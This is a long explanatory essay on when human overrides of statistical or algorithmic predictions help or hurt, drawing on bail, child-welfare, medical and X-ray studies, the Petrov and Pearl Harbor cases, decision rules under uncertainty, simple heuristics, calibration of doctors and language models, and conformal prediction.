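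In a broken-leg case, a model's prediction is wrong because the model lacks a rare and decisive fact. A broken leg is a persuasive example because a doctor can confirm it with an X-ray and everyone agrees that it would keep a person at home that evening. Most of the exceptions that people claim are much weaker. If a parole board member thinks a prisoner seemed sincere, other members may disagree, and even real sincerity may have little to do with what the prisoner does after release.

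In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula seem to find too many exceptions, so that they reverse more correct predictions than wrong ones. They suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode formulas less often, but said that nobody had studied this adequately.

### What an override has to achieve

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. An operator overrides it in 100 of the 1,000 and is right in 40. Since there are only two possible answers, the model would have been right in the other 60. Her overrides add 40 correct answers and lose 60, which leaves 780, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. To keep accuracy at 80%, she would have to be right in half of her overrides.

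| Overrides that are right, out of 100 | Correct answers in 1,000 cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 740 | 74% |
| 40 | 780 | 78% |
| 50 | 800 | 80% |
| 70 | 840 | 84% |

If the operator overrides the model in a share k of all cases and is right in a share q of those, accuracy changes by k × (2q − 1).

The operator who is right in 40 of 100 cases lowers accuracy, but she does know something, because she is twice as good as chance at finding the model's mistakes. The model is wrong in 20% of all cases, so she would have been right in only 20 if she had picked the 100 at random.

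The more accurate the model, the harder it is for the operator's overrides to break even. If the model were right in 950 of 1,000 cases, its error rate in the cases she overrides would need to be ten times its overall rate.

Overrides that are right half the time break even only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. On a ward where missing a collapse is 19 times as bad as a wasted call, a nurse who raises an alarm against the score's advice needs to be right only one time in 20 to break even, while a nurse who cancels an alarm needs to be right 19 times in 20. This is a good argument for the Royal College of Physicians' rule that a nurse can raise an alarm alone but not cancel one.

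### Judges who overruled a score

American bail courts provide some of the best evidence on real overrides. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared its choices with judges' actual decisions. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. Those judges hadn't seen the algorithm's predictions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a judge who sees a score and can overrule it does better than the score alone.

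Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points system scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The city updated the system several times to keep up with changes in its defendants, and stopped using it in early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

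A judge who releases hardly anyone will see few of her defendants arrested again, however bad her predictions are. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the records, so nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. This is called the selective-labels problem. Suppose the score would release 100 defendants but a judge released only 80 of them, and 8 of those missed court or got in trouble with the police again. The score's failure rate is 8% if the other 20 would all have behaved well, and 28% if none of them would have. The judge may have kept those 20 in jail because of something she knew, so it would be unfair to assume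 that they were like the 80 she released. In the bail study, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98% under the most extreme assumptions.

Angelova and colleagues got around this problem by using the court's rota, which assigns defendants arrested at about the same time and place to judges largely by chance. The judges therefore see similar groups of people. Some judges release nearly everyone, so their records show what happens when defendants whom a stricter judge would detain are released. For defendants below each cut-off on the score, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the failure rate among those released, then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a similar idea when they compared emergency shifts.

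On average, the judges' choices led to failure rates 2.4 percentage points higher than the score would have produced at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to detain at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so a different view of which failures matter doesn't seem to explain the judges' worse performance.

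The averages also suggest that the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% failed, while the estimated failure rate if they had released everyone is 14.7%. Out of 1,000 defendants, that means about 132 failures among the 830 released and 147 among all 1,000. The 170 in jail would have added only 15 failures, a rate of about 9%. That rate is very rough, because a slightly different line would change it a lot, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges were mostly spotting hidden dangers.

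The successful minority matters most to the question of context, but the evidence about it is weaker. It is 10% of 62 judges, or about six people, and the standard error on that share is about six percentage points. Judges who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second, which suggests that the differences between judges reflect skill rather than luck. But when the researchers studied how the better judges decided, their "high-skill" group included anyone with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the score. The group may therefore include judges who probably did worse than the score.

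With that caution, the better judges seem to have used information that the score left out. Angelova and colleagues predicted the judges' decisions from the facts in the score, as Goldberg had done with his clinical psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than the models of their own decisions, as Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges did better than theirs, so their departures from their usual rule must have reflected some real information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

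The best judges may have "something like local knowledge", as Sunstein says in the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, but most of it was in a written report. The judges generally made up their minds from that report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and few questions. The report described the charges in detail and gave the defendant's address, and in about one case in ten it noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community. The score ignored these facts, but a better model could include them. The study is therefore good evidence that some people can beat a simple points system by using facts that it leaves out, but much weaker evidence that a machine couldn't use those facts.

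People don't automatically benefit from having more facts. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated and extended an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm. When both received a richer set of risk factors, the algorithms predicted better than the people. A judge's overrides also reflect more than what the judge knows. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation by itself raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow the advice take less of the blame if the decision turns out badly.

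### When the score itself was wrong

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a computer showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. Some high-risk calls also carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff sometimes saw the wrong score because a software fault fed the model incorrect inputs, often zeros where the family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the staff did.

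Staff investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher and around 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. In that range, more than half of the investigated calls with understated scores led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls.

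So automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, hadn't taken over among the staff. But they had the correct records in front of them, as well as whatever the caller had said, while the model had bad data, a problem that a programmer could fix. They may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the score, since a worker who thought that a call sounded serious would have produced the same figures.

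The study's main measure also favours the corrected score. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly measured whether staff agreed with that score, which can still be wrong about a child. The figures on services are a more independent check, but they exist only for families who were investigated, which is the selective-labels problem again. Finally, these workers had learned to read the records before the score existed. Someone who starts the job with the score already on the screen may never learn to read them as well.

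### Patients whom no algorithm can tell apart

In both of these studies, it is hard to separate what people knew from what a better model could have worked out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose a direct test. The researcher finds a group of cases that none of the available algorithms can tell apart, then checks whether experts' opinions still predict what happened within that group. If they do, the experts are adding something those algorithms lack.

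The simplest form of the test uses patients with identical records. Suppose there are 100 of them, and 40 go on to have a serious problem. An algorithm that sees only the record has to treat all 100 the same way, so the most it can get right is 60, by predicting that nobody will have a problem. A doctor who has met the patients admits 60 of them, including 34 of the 40, and sends the other 40 home. She is right about 34 of those she admits and 34 of those she sends home, or 68 in all.

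Identical records are rare, so the researchers use a looser definition. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every available model f,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X stands for the recorded facts, Y for the outcome and α for a small number. Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group, every available model's predictions are almost unrelated to the outcome. The researchers prove that if an expert's opinions have a covariance of c with the outcome in the group, a simple formula based on those opinions will have a mean squared error at least 4c² lower than any of the models, give or take 2α. For the doctor above, c is 0.34 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.10, so the error falls by at least 0.04, from 0.24 to 0.20 or less.

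Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. An emergency doctor had decided whether to admit each one. The standard aid for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a total between 0 and 23. Under the guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition.

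| Who is admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Share of those in need who are admitted | Share of the rest who are sent home | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the most accurate rule would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed help. The doctors' 55% accuracy looks bad because they admitted almost anyone who might be in danger, but at the same level of safety, they did about as well as the score.

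Grouping patients by identical facts didn't work well for the test, because it split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Alur and colleagues instead used small decision trees, models that ask up to three yes-or-no questions in a row. They sorted patients until no such tree could do much to separate those within a group, which gave seven groups. Among the 724 patients held back for checking, the doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes within these groups, so the doctors had picked up something that no small tree could get from the nine facts.

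The practical gain was small, however. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also looked at rules that use doctors only where they help most. One rule left a single group of patients to the doctors and made the same decision for everyone within each of the other groups, which automated 86% of the decisions. It reduced the share of patients admitted unnecessarily from 77.0% to 53.6%, but it identified only 97.4% of those who needed admission, below the guideline minimum of 99%.

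An X-ray study by three of the same researchers shows even more clearly that having real information may not be enough to make overrides pay. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, used 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms had checked for a fully or partly collapsed lung. In 148 cases, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms said yes. Three radiologists each read the same images and correctly said no to some of them. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 didn't, which makes it possible to count what would have happened if each radiologist had been free to overrule the algorithms:

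| Radiologist | Overrides | Right | Change in correct answers, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 18 | +1 |
| Second | 49 | 20 | −9 |
| Third | 15 | 8 | +1 |

All three radiologists beat the algorithms on the study's correlation measure, because algorithms that label everyone sick can't separate the sick from the healthy. Yet two of the radiologists would have gained one correct answer, and the other would have lost nine. If treating a healthy person is much worse than missing a collapsed lung, even the second radiologist's overrides could be worthwhile, but missing a collapsed lung is usually worse.

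These radiologists saw only the image, so private information about the patient can't explain their results; they read the same image differently. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have given the human readers a slight advantage.

Both results depend on which algorithms are in the comparison. Doctors who add something to a three-question tree might add nothing to a larger model that uses the whole medical record. The test also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, so it does not measure any advantage people have when conditions change.

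### A missile warning in 1983

One famous override took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, watching for American nuclear missiles. A satellite system reported a launch, then four more. It was a tense time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to strike back. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rockets.

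In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons. His training had led him to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, and it made little sense to start a nuclear war with five. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Radar stations on the ground had not confirmed the launches, though they could not have seen the missiles until later in their flight.

All three meanings of context apply. The radar reports were missing facts that engineers could have fed into an automatic system. The angle of the sun that night was a condition the designers hadn't allowed for. His point about the number of missiles was a judgment of relevance. The system could count launches, but it apparently had no rule for treating a small number as a reason for doubt.

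Once someone has thought of this reason, a formula can use it too. Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then multiply the odds of a false alarm over an attack by 50. These numbers are invented. Nobody knew the real ones, and Petrov later said he had thought the chances were about even.

Petrov's decision may have prevented a catastrophe, although his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But it proves little about how often operators should overrule an alarm. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or Russia, so an operator who dismissed every warning of one would have been right every time. One success can't show that Petrov's knowledge made him more accurate than that operator. We also know his name because he was right, so to judge the skill of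 officers like him, we would need a record of all the warnings they dismissed, including true ones.

On 7 December 1941, soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii told Lieutenant Kermit Tyler that a large group of aircraft was approaching. Tyler knew, though the radar screen didn't show it, that a flight of American bombers was due from California that morning, so he told the soldiers not to worry. He was right about the bombers, and that seemed to him a good reason to dismiss the warning, but the aircraft on the radar were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor.

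### What language models can pick up

The sociologist's equation had no variable for a broken leg, but a language model given a note that the professor broke his leg this morning can conclude that he will probably stay at home. It doesn't need past cases of professors with broken legs, because its training text contains plenty about how broken legs affect people. The model can therefore use facts missing from the equation, and nobody has to decide in advance which facts are relevant.

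Much of the operators' extra knowledge in these studies was already in words, or could easily have been. The bail judges had a written report, and the hotline staff had just listened to a caller. Alur and colleagues note that doctors' free-form notes may contain information missing from the tables in a medical record. Their method can treat such notes as the expert's contribution, but a language model could also read them as part of the patient's record. Two patients with the same nine facts would rarely have the same notes. Repeating the bleeding study with a good language model among the available algorithms would test current machines much more fairly than a comparison with three-question trees, and the doctors might well have less to add.

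Part of the model's gain would still come from human judgment, because a nurse who writes "looks unwell, worried about her" has already noticed the problem and decided that it matters. Cameras and sensors could supply some of what she is too busy to write down, at least for things the hospital thinks to measure.

Language models can also adapt faster than statistical models when the world changes. Nobody can refit a statistical model until new cases come in, but staff can tell a language model in one sentence that the hospital has switched painkillers or that a new virus is causing fevers. However, someone has to know about the change and think to mention it. A model that searches the news may find reports of a pandemic without being told, but staff would still have to tell it that one ward has a faulty thermometer.

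Meehl's warning applies to language models too. A long set of notes contains dozens of details that could serve as a reason for departing from the score, and a model can write a convincing paragraph about any of them. A hospital could test the model's judgment by having it propose overrides of the ward score for a few months, without showing them to staff, and counting how many were right. The count would still be subject to the problem of selective labels, because when the model proposed cancelling an alarm, doctors would have treated the patient anyway, and nobody could be sure what would have happened without treatment.

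## Uncertainty: known odds, unknown odds and surprise

An operator can have every recorded fact about a situation and still not know what will happen next. For example, an ambulance crew might have to take a patient to a specialist hospital by one of two routes. Route A crosses a bridge and takes 30 minutes if the bridge is open, or 90 if it is closed and the crew has to turn back and go round. Route B always takes 50 minutes. The crew's choice depends on how likely the bridge is to be closed, and on how much anyone knows about that likelihood.

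In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated uncertainty that people can measure, as fire insurers do using long records of similar buildings, from uncertainty about cases too unusual to have such records. **Risk** is uncertainty with known probabilities. The crew faces risk if records show that the bridge is closed on 20% of evenings like this one. **Ambiguity** is uncertainty with unknown probabilities. The crew faces ambiguity if the bridge reopened last week after repairs and nobody can say how reliable it is now. A **surprise** is an outcome that nobody listed, such as an overturned lorry on Route B, which was supposed to take 50 minutes every time.

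Other writers use these words differently. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) collected 14 definitions from three decades of research. They found that the meaning of a word varied between authors, who also used different words for the same concept.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat risk and ambiguity differently even when the stakes are the same. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You name a colour, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win $100 if the colour matches. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they want to draw from the urn with the known mixture.

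No set of probabilities can explain that preference. If you would rather bet on the known urn whether the bet is on red or on black, you must think each colour has less than a 50% chance in the other urn. The two chances then add up to less than 100%, although every ball is either red or black. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but later experiments confirmed the pattern. Some of the people he asked knew the theory well and kept their preferences after seeing the contradiction.

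By the standard of expected utility, avoiding a bet just because its odds are unknown is a mistake, but there are some sensible reasons to do it. Whoever filled the unknown urn may want you to lose, and an operator who relies on published odds can more easily explain a bad result. But a crew that always avoids the repaired bridge will never find out how often it is open.

### Four ways to choose a route

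With a known 20% chance of closure, Route A takes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 minutes on average. This is less than Route B's 50, so a crew that minimises **expected value**, here the average journey time, takes Route A. If the chance of closure is p, Route A averages 30 + 60p minutes, which is less than Route B's time whenever p is below one third.

Now suppose the planners can only say that the chance is between 10% and 50%. Route A's average could then be from 36 to 60 minutes. **Robust optimisation** picks the action with the best worst-case result across all the assumptions the planners consider plausible. The worst average is 60 minutes for Route A and 50 for Route B, so this rule picks Route B.

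The rule's weak point is that its choice depends on the range. If the planners had set the upper limit at 30%, Route A's worst average would have been 48 minutes and the rule would have picked it. Whoever sets the limit is more or less choosing the route, and they have to use judgment, because planners with good records of closures wouldn't need a range.

A **chance constraint** limits the probability of an unacceptable result. Suppose the patient has to arrive within an hour and the hospital wants to be 95% certain of it. Route A meets the deadline only 80% of the time, so the crew must take Route B. The hospital uses this rule because it cares more about the deadline than about the average journey time, not because the odds are ambiguous. Everyone may agree that Route A is late 20% of the time. One drawback is that the rule treats arriving a minute late as just as bad as arriving half an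 hour late.

The crew could also ask someone at the bridge. If the bridge is open, they take Route A and arrive in 30 minutes, and if it is closed, they take Route B and arrive in 50. The average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 minutes, 8 fewer than their best average of 42 without asking. This improvement is the **value of information**, and a call is worth making if it takes less than 8 minutes. If the person at the bridge is right only nine times in ten, the value drops to 5.6 minutes.

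| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average of 42 minutes for A, 50 for B | A |
| Robust optimisation | Worst average of 60 minutes for A, 50 for B | B |
| Chance constraint | 80% chance of meeting the deadline for A, 100% for B | B |
| Value of information | Average of 34 minutes plus the call, against 42 | Call first, if it takes under 8 minutes |

A reliable three-minute call to the bridge would largely settle the disagreement. The average journey becomes 37 minutes, and the crew never takes longer than 53, so they meet the deadline every time. Even if the chance of closure is 50%, the average is only 43 minutes. Checking is often more useful than arguing about the right attitude to uncertainty. But a call doesn't help when nobody is at the bridge, or when the patient can't wait three minutes.

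### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage answered Knight by arguing that a consistent person always has probabilities, because her willingness to bet reveals them. If the crew would accept a bet at odds of four to one that the bridge is open, they are treating the chance of closure as 20%, even if they have no records. On this view there is no ambiguity, and expected utility applies to every case. Ellsberg designed his urns to challenge this theory.

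Savage himself meant his theory only for what he called small worlds, simplified situations with a manageable list of possibilities. He compared the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". The first, taken to its extreme, tells a person to consider every possible consequence of every possible plan before acting. Savage thought this was ridiculous, since nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. He had no exact rule for when a simplification was safe and left that to judgment.

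The ambulance example is a very small world, in which the bridge is open or closed and nothing else can happen. All four rules consider only those two possibilities, so none of them protects the crew from the lorry on Route B. Even robust optimisation can account for a blocked Route B only if the planner has thought of it.

Planners can still prepare for surprise in a general way by leaving spare time or choosing a road with more places to turn off. Engineers can also have a model raise a warning when a case looks unlike the cases it learned from. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) includes such warnings, but points out that "unlike" is poorly defined without further assumptions about how the world might change. The warnings therefore still depend partly on anticipating those changes.

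### What people do instead

Lipshitz and Strauss studied how people handle uncertainty when they aren't given a list of possibilities. They asked 102 students at the Israel Defense Forces' staff college, most of them officers, to describe a decision they had made under uncertainty. The students wrote their accounts before the course began, so that its theories wouldn't influence them. Lipshitz and Strauss counted any doubt that blocked or delayed action as uncertainty.

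The textbook method, as they summarise it, is to reduce the uncertainty, put numbers on whatever remains, and plug the numbers into a formal model. Not one of the 102 accounts gave any sign of the officer putting numbers on the uncertainty. They found five strategies instead:

| Strategy | Share of 122 instances | What the ambulance crew might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction: seeking information or advice, or following procedure | 25% | Call the bridge |
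| Forestalling: preparing for a bad outcome | 23% | Take Route A, but put a helicopter on standby |
| Assumption-based reasoning: filling a gap with a belief they are ready to drop | 22% | Assume that the bridge is open because traffic is moving, and turn off if it stops |
| Weighing pros and cons | 19% | Compare the advantages of each route |
| Suppression: ignoring the doubt, or gambling | 11% | Take Route A and hope |

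The officers chose their strategy partly by the kind of doubt they had. When they were torn between options, they weighed pros and cons in 47% of cases. When they couldn't make sense of a situation, they most often tried to find out more. But when they lacked information, they looked for it in only 19% of cases and relied on assumptions in 33%. This is understandable, since officers in military operations often can't get the missing information in time.

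Lipshitz and Strauss cite research on the assumptions fighter pilots make about uncertain threats. If their sensors confirm a threat but can't identify it, pilots assume the worst. If the sensors can't confirm that there is a threat, pilots tend to assume that there isn't one, because dodging an imaginary missile could take them into range of a real one. They apply something like a worst-case rule, but only when it is unlikely to create a worse danger.

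These accounts don't show that the strategies work. The officers wrote from memory, for an instructor, and probably played down the times they had ignored a problem or taken a gamble. Some of the strategies resemble the formal rules. A crew that calls the bridge is gathering information, and a crew that puts a helicopter on standby is guarding against a bad case, as a robust planner would, but the crews don't calculate how much the information or the protection is worth.

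### When simple rules predict better

The officers usually weighed pros and cons crudely. In 20 instances they chose one of their initial options, and in 15 of those they chose the one with more advantages or fewer drawbacks on a simple count. Psychologists use the term "tallying" for counting reasons without weighting them. Dawes had already shown that equal weights do nearly as well as carefully fitted ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that simple rules are often more accurate than complex methods, as well as quicker.

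In one reported comparison on 20 data sets, each method was used to judge which of two things scored higher, such as which of two schools had more dropouts. On average, tallying and a rule called take-the-best both predicted new cases better than multiple regression, the standard way of fitting weights. Take-the-best goes through the reasons in order of reliability and chooses an option using the first one that separates the two. Regression did better only on the cases used to fit it.

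The explanation starts from a standard result in statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is how far a method is off on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to another. The last term is randomness in the outcomes, which no method can remove. Gigerenzer and Brighton call this randomness noise, but it is different from the inconsistency between human judgments that made Goldberg's psychologists less accurate.

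The bridge can show how a biased method wins. Suppose the true chance of closure is 10% on Mondays and rises by 5 percentage points a day to 30% on Fridays. A planner who doesn't know this has to estimate the chances from records. She could calculate a separate rate for each weekday, or ignore the weekday and use one rate for the whole week. She could also use a mixture that pulls each weekday's rate towards the overall one. The typical errors, in percentage points, are:

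| Records available | Separate rate for each weekday | One rate for all days | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 19.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| 40 weeks | 6.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |

The single rate is biased because it averages 20%, while the true rate is different on every day except Wednesday. The separate rates are right on average, but after four weeks each depends on only four observations, and one closure moves Monday's rate from 0% to 25%. As a result, they are badly wrong in almost any particular month. After about 25 weeks, they become more accurate than the single rate.

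Gigerenzer and Brighton give an example from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize partly for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement money equally among his investments. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared that equal split with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. Each optimising method repeatedly used ten years of data to select investments for the next month, while the equal split used no data. The equal split ranked first of the 15 on one measure of risk-adjusted returns and fifth on another, and none of the optimising methods consistently beat it. DeMiguel's team estimated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better.

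This is a serious problem for the view that more calculation is always better, but it isn't an argument against statistical models, because a good model can also be biased on purpose. Statisticians call this regularisation, and the mixture in the last column of the bridge table is an example. It gives each weekday's own rate a weight of only 14% after four weeks and 62% after 40 weeks, and it beats both other methods each time. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves mention ridge regression, a common regularised method, as another case in which adding bias reduces the total error.

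*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) applies the idea to the simple rules. It builds tallying and take-the-best into regression models as starting assumptions, which guide the predictions when data are scarce and matter less as data accumulate. On this view, a simple rule is a model with an assumption so strong that no amount of data can change it. It does well when the assumption is roughly right and data are scarce, but it keeps making the same error as more data become available.

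The simple rules keep some advantage in practice. My mixture in the table uses the best possible weights, but a planner would have to estimate them, with some error, so the mixture would be a poor guide to ordinary performance if taken too literally.

 With very few records, a rule that leaves nothing to estimate can still come out ahead.

A computer can divide money by 25 as easily as a person can, so none of this shows that people beat computers. People more often contribute by finding the rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experienced retail managers who classify customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. This rule was more accurate than a sophisticated statistical model. But the managers had to know which simple rule suited their shops, and the same kind of rule fails elsewhere.

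### Knowing how much you know

In their review *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe a common view among researchers that the more uncertain a task is, the stronger the case for keeping a person involved. On this view, people can improvise and settle for a good enough answer, while automated systems tend to be brittle. Irons and colleagues also say that uncertainty makes both people and machines slower and less accurate, so supporting the claim requires comparing the two.

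Experts' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 doctors two easier and two harder written cases. The doctors were right about 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked finance chiefs for ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return. The ranges contained it 36% of the time.

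Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated. When they give a 30% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 30% of those days. They make the same kind of forecast every day and find out the next day whether it rained, which is the sort of practice Kahneman and Klein say intuition needs.

Language models tend to be overconfident too. Trent Cash and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, compared four of them with people on tasks such as predicting American football results and answering trivia questions. Both groups were overconfident, and the models' confidence was slightly more accurate overall. But people adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done, while ChatGPT and Gemini often did not.

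The results for medical questions are more worrying. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked 12 models nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was too cautious, with an average confidence of 63% when it was right 74% of the time. A much weaker model gave an average confidence of 76% but was right only 46% of the time. Even GPT-4o was only about 5 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a doctor could hardly use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

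Developers have since replaced these models, so a hospital would need new figures for whichever one it planned to use. Still, the evidence from 2025 suggests that neither people nor language models judge their own uncertainty well. Models have a practical advantage because engineers can correct their stated confidence afterwards, which is much harder to do with a surgeon's. If a model's answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a program can display 70% instead.

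How much calibration matters depends on the decision. A common measure sorts forecasts into groups by their stated probability and calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of forecasts in the group) × |stated probability − actual frequency|

Suppose two forecasters each predict bridge closures for 100 evenings. Both say 10% on 60 evenings and 30% on the other 40, so the crew always takes Route A. The first forecaster is wrong only about the "10%" evenings, when the bridge is actually closed 20% of the time. The second is wrong only about the "30%" evenings, when it is closed 45% of the time. Both have a calibration error of 0.06. The first forecaster's mistake is harmless, because Route A is still quicker on average at 20%. The second forecaster's mistake sends the crew over the bridge on 40 evenings when Route A averages 57 minutes and is no longer the quicker choice. As Canal and colleagues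 point out, a probability needs to be accurate mainly near the point where it would change the decision.

### A guarantee, with conditions

Conformal prediction adds reliable margins of error to the predictions of almost any model. Suppose a model forecasts journey times, and a dispatcher sets aside 99 past journeys that it wasn't trained on. She works out how wrong each forecast was and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 12 minutes, each new forecast gets a margin of 12 minutes either way.

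If the new journey is the same sort as the 99 past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error. In general, with n past cases and a permitted failure rate of α, the dispatcher uses the past error in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This works even if the model is inaccurate, but the margins will be wide.

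The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the 100 journeys would not change their probabilities. If roadworks begin after the dispatcher has collected her 99 journeys, the new journey is no longer exchangeable with the others, and the 95% figure may be wrong.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all journeys. If the bridge is closed on 5% of evenings, the margins could be wrong on every one of those evenings and right on all the rest, and the guarantee would still be true. Some versions aim for reliable margins within particular groups of cases, but they need enough past cases in each group.

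For a diagnosis, conformal prediction gives a set of possible diseases instead of a range of minutes. A set that included every disease would always contain the right answer but would be useless, so Canal and colleagues recommend looking at the size of the sets as well as how often they contain the right answer. Conformal prediction is a good tool for risk when nobody trusts the model's own probabilities, but it can't identify outcomes missing from the model's list, such as an unlisted disease.

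### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 took off from LaGuardia airport in New York and hit a flock of geese at about 3,000 feet. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. People often cite the flight as proof that human judgment can do what no calculation could.

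The written procedure failed in the way Savage's limit would suggest. According to the accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, Airbus wrote its checklist for losing both engines on the assumption that this would happen above 20,000 feet, the most probable case because planes spend most of their time there. Nobody at Airbus had considered writing a checklist for low altitude. The crew of flight 1549 had time for only most of the first part of the three-part checklist and never reached the instructions for landing on water.

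Sullenberger filled one of the gaps himself by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, almost immediately. The pilots would not have reached that step if they had followed the checklist in order. Starting the unit kept the plane's stall protection working.

That protection mattered because he was flying more slowly than he intended. He told investigators that he thought he had kept to a safe speed, but the flight recorder showed that he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed for the last 200 feet. The NTSB attributed this partly to stress and workload. The pilot's judgment was therefore more useful than the checklist in handling the surprise, but a computer helped guard against a mistake he didn't know he was making.

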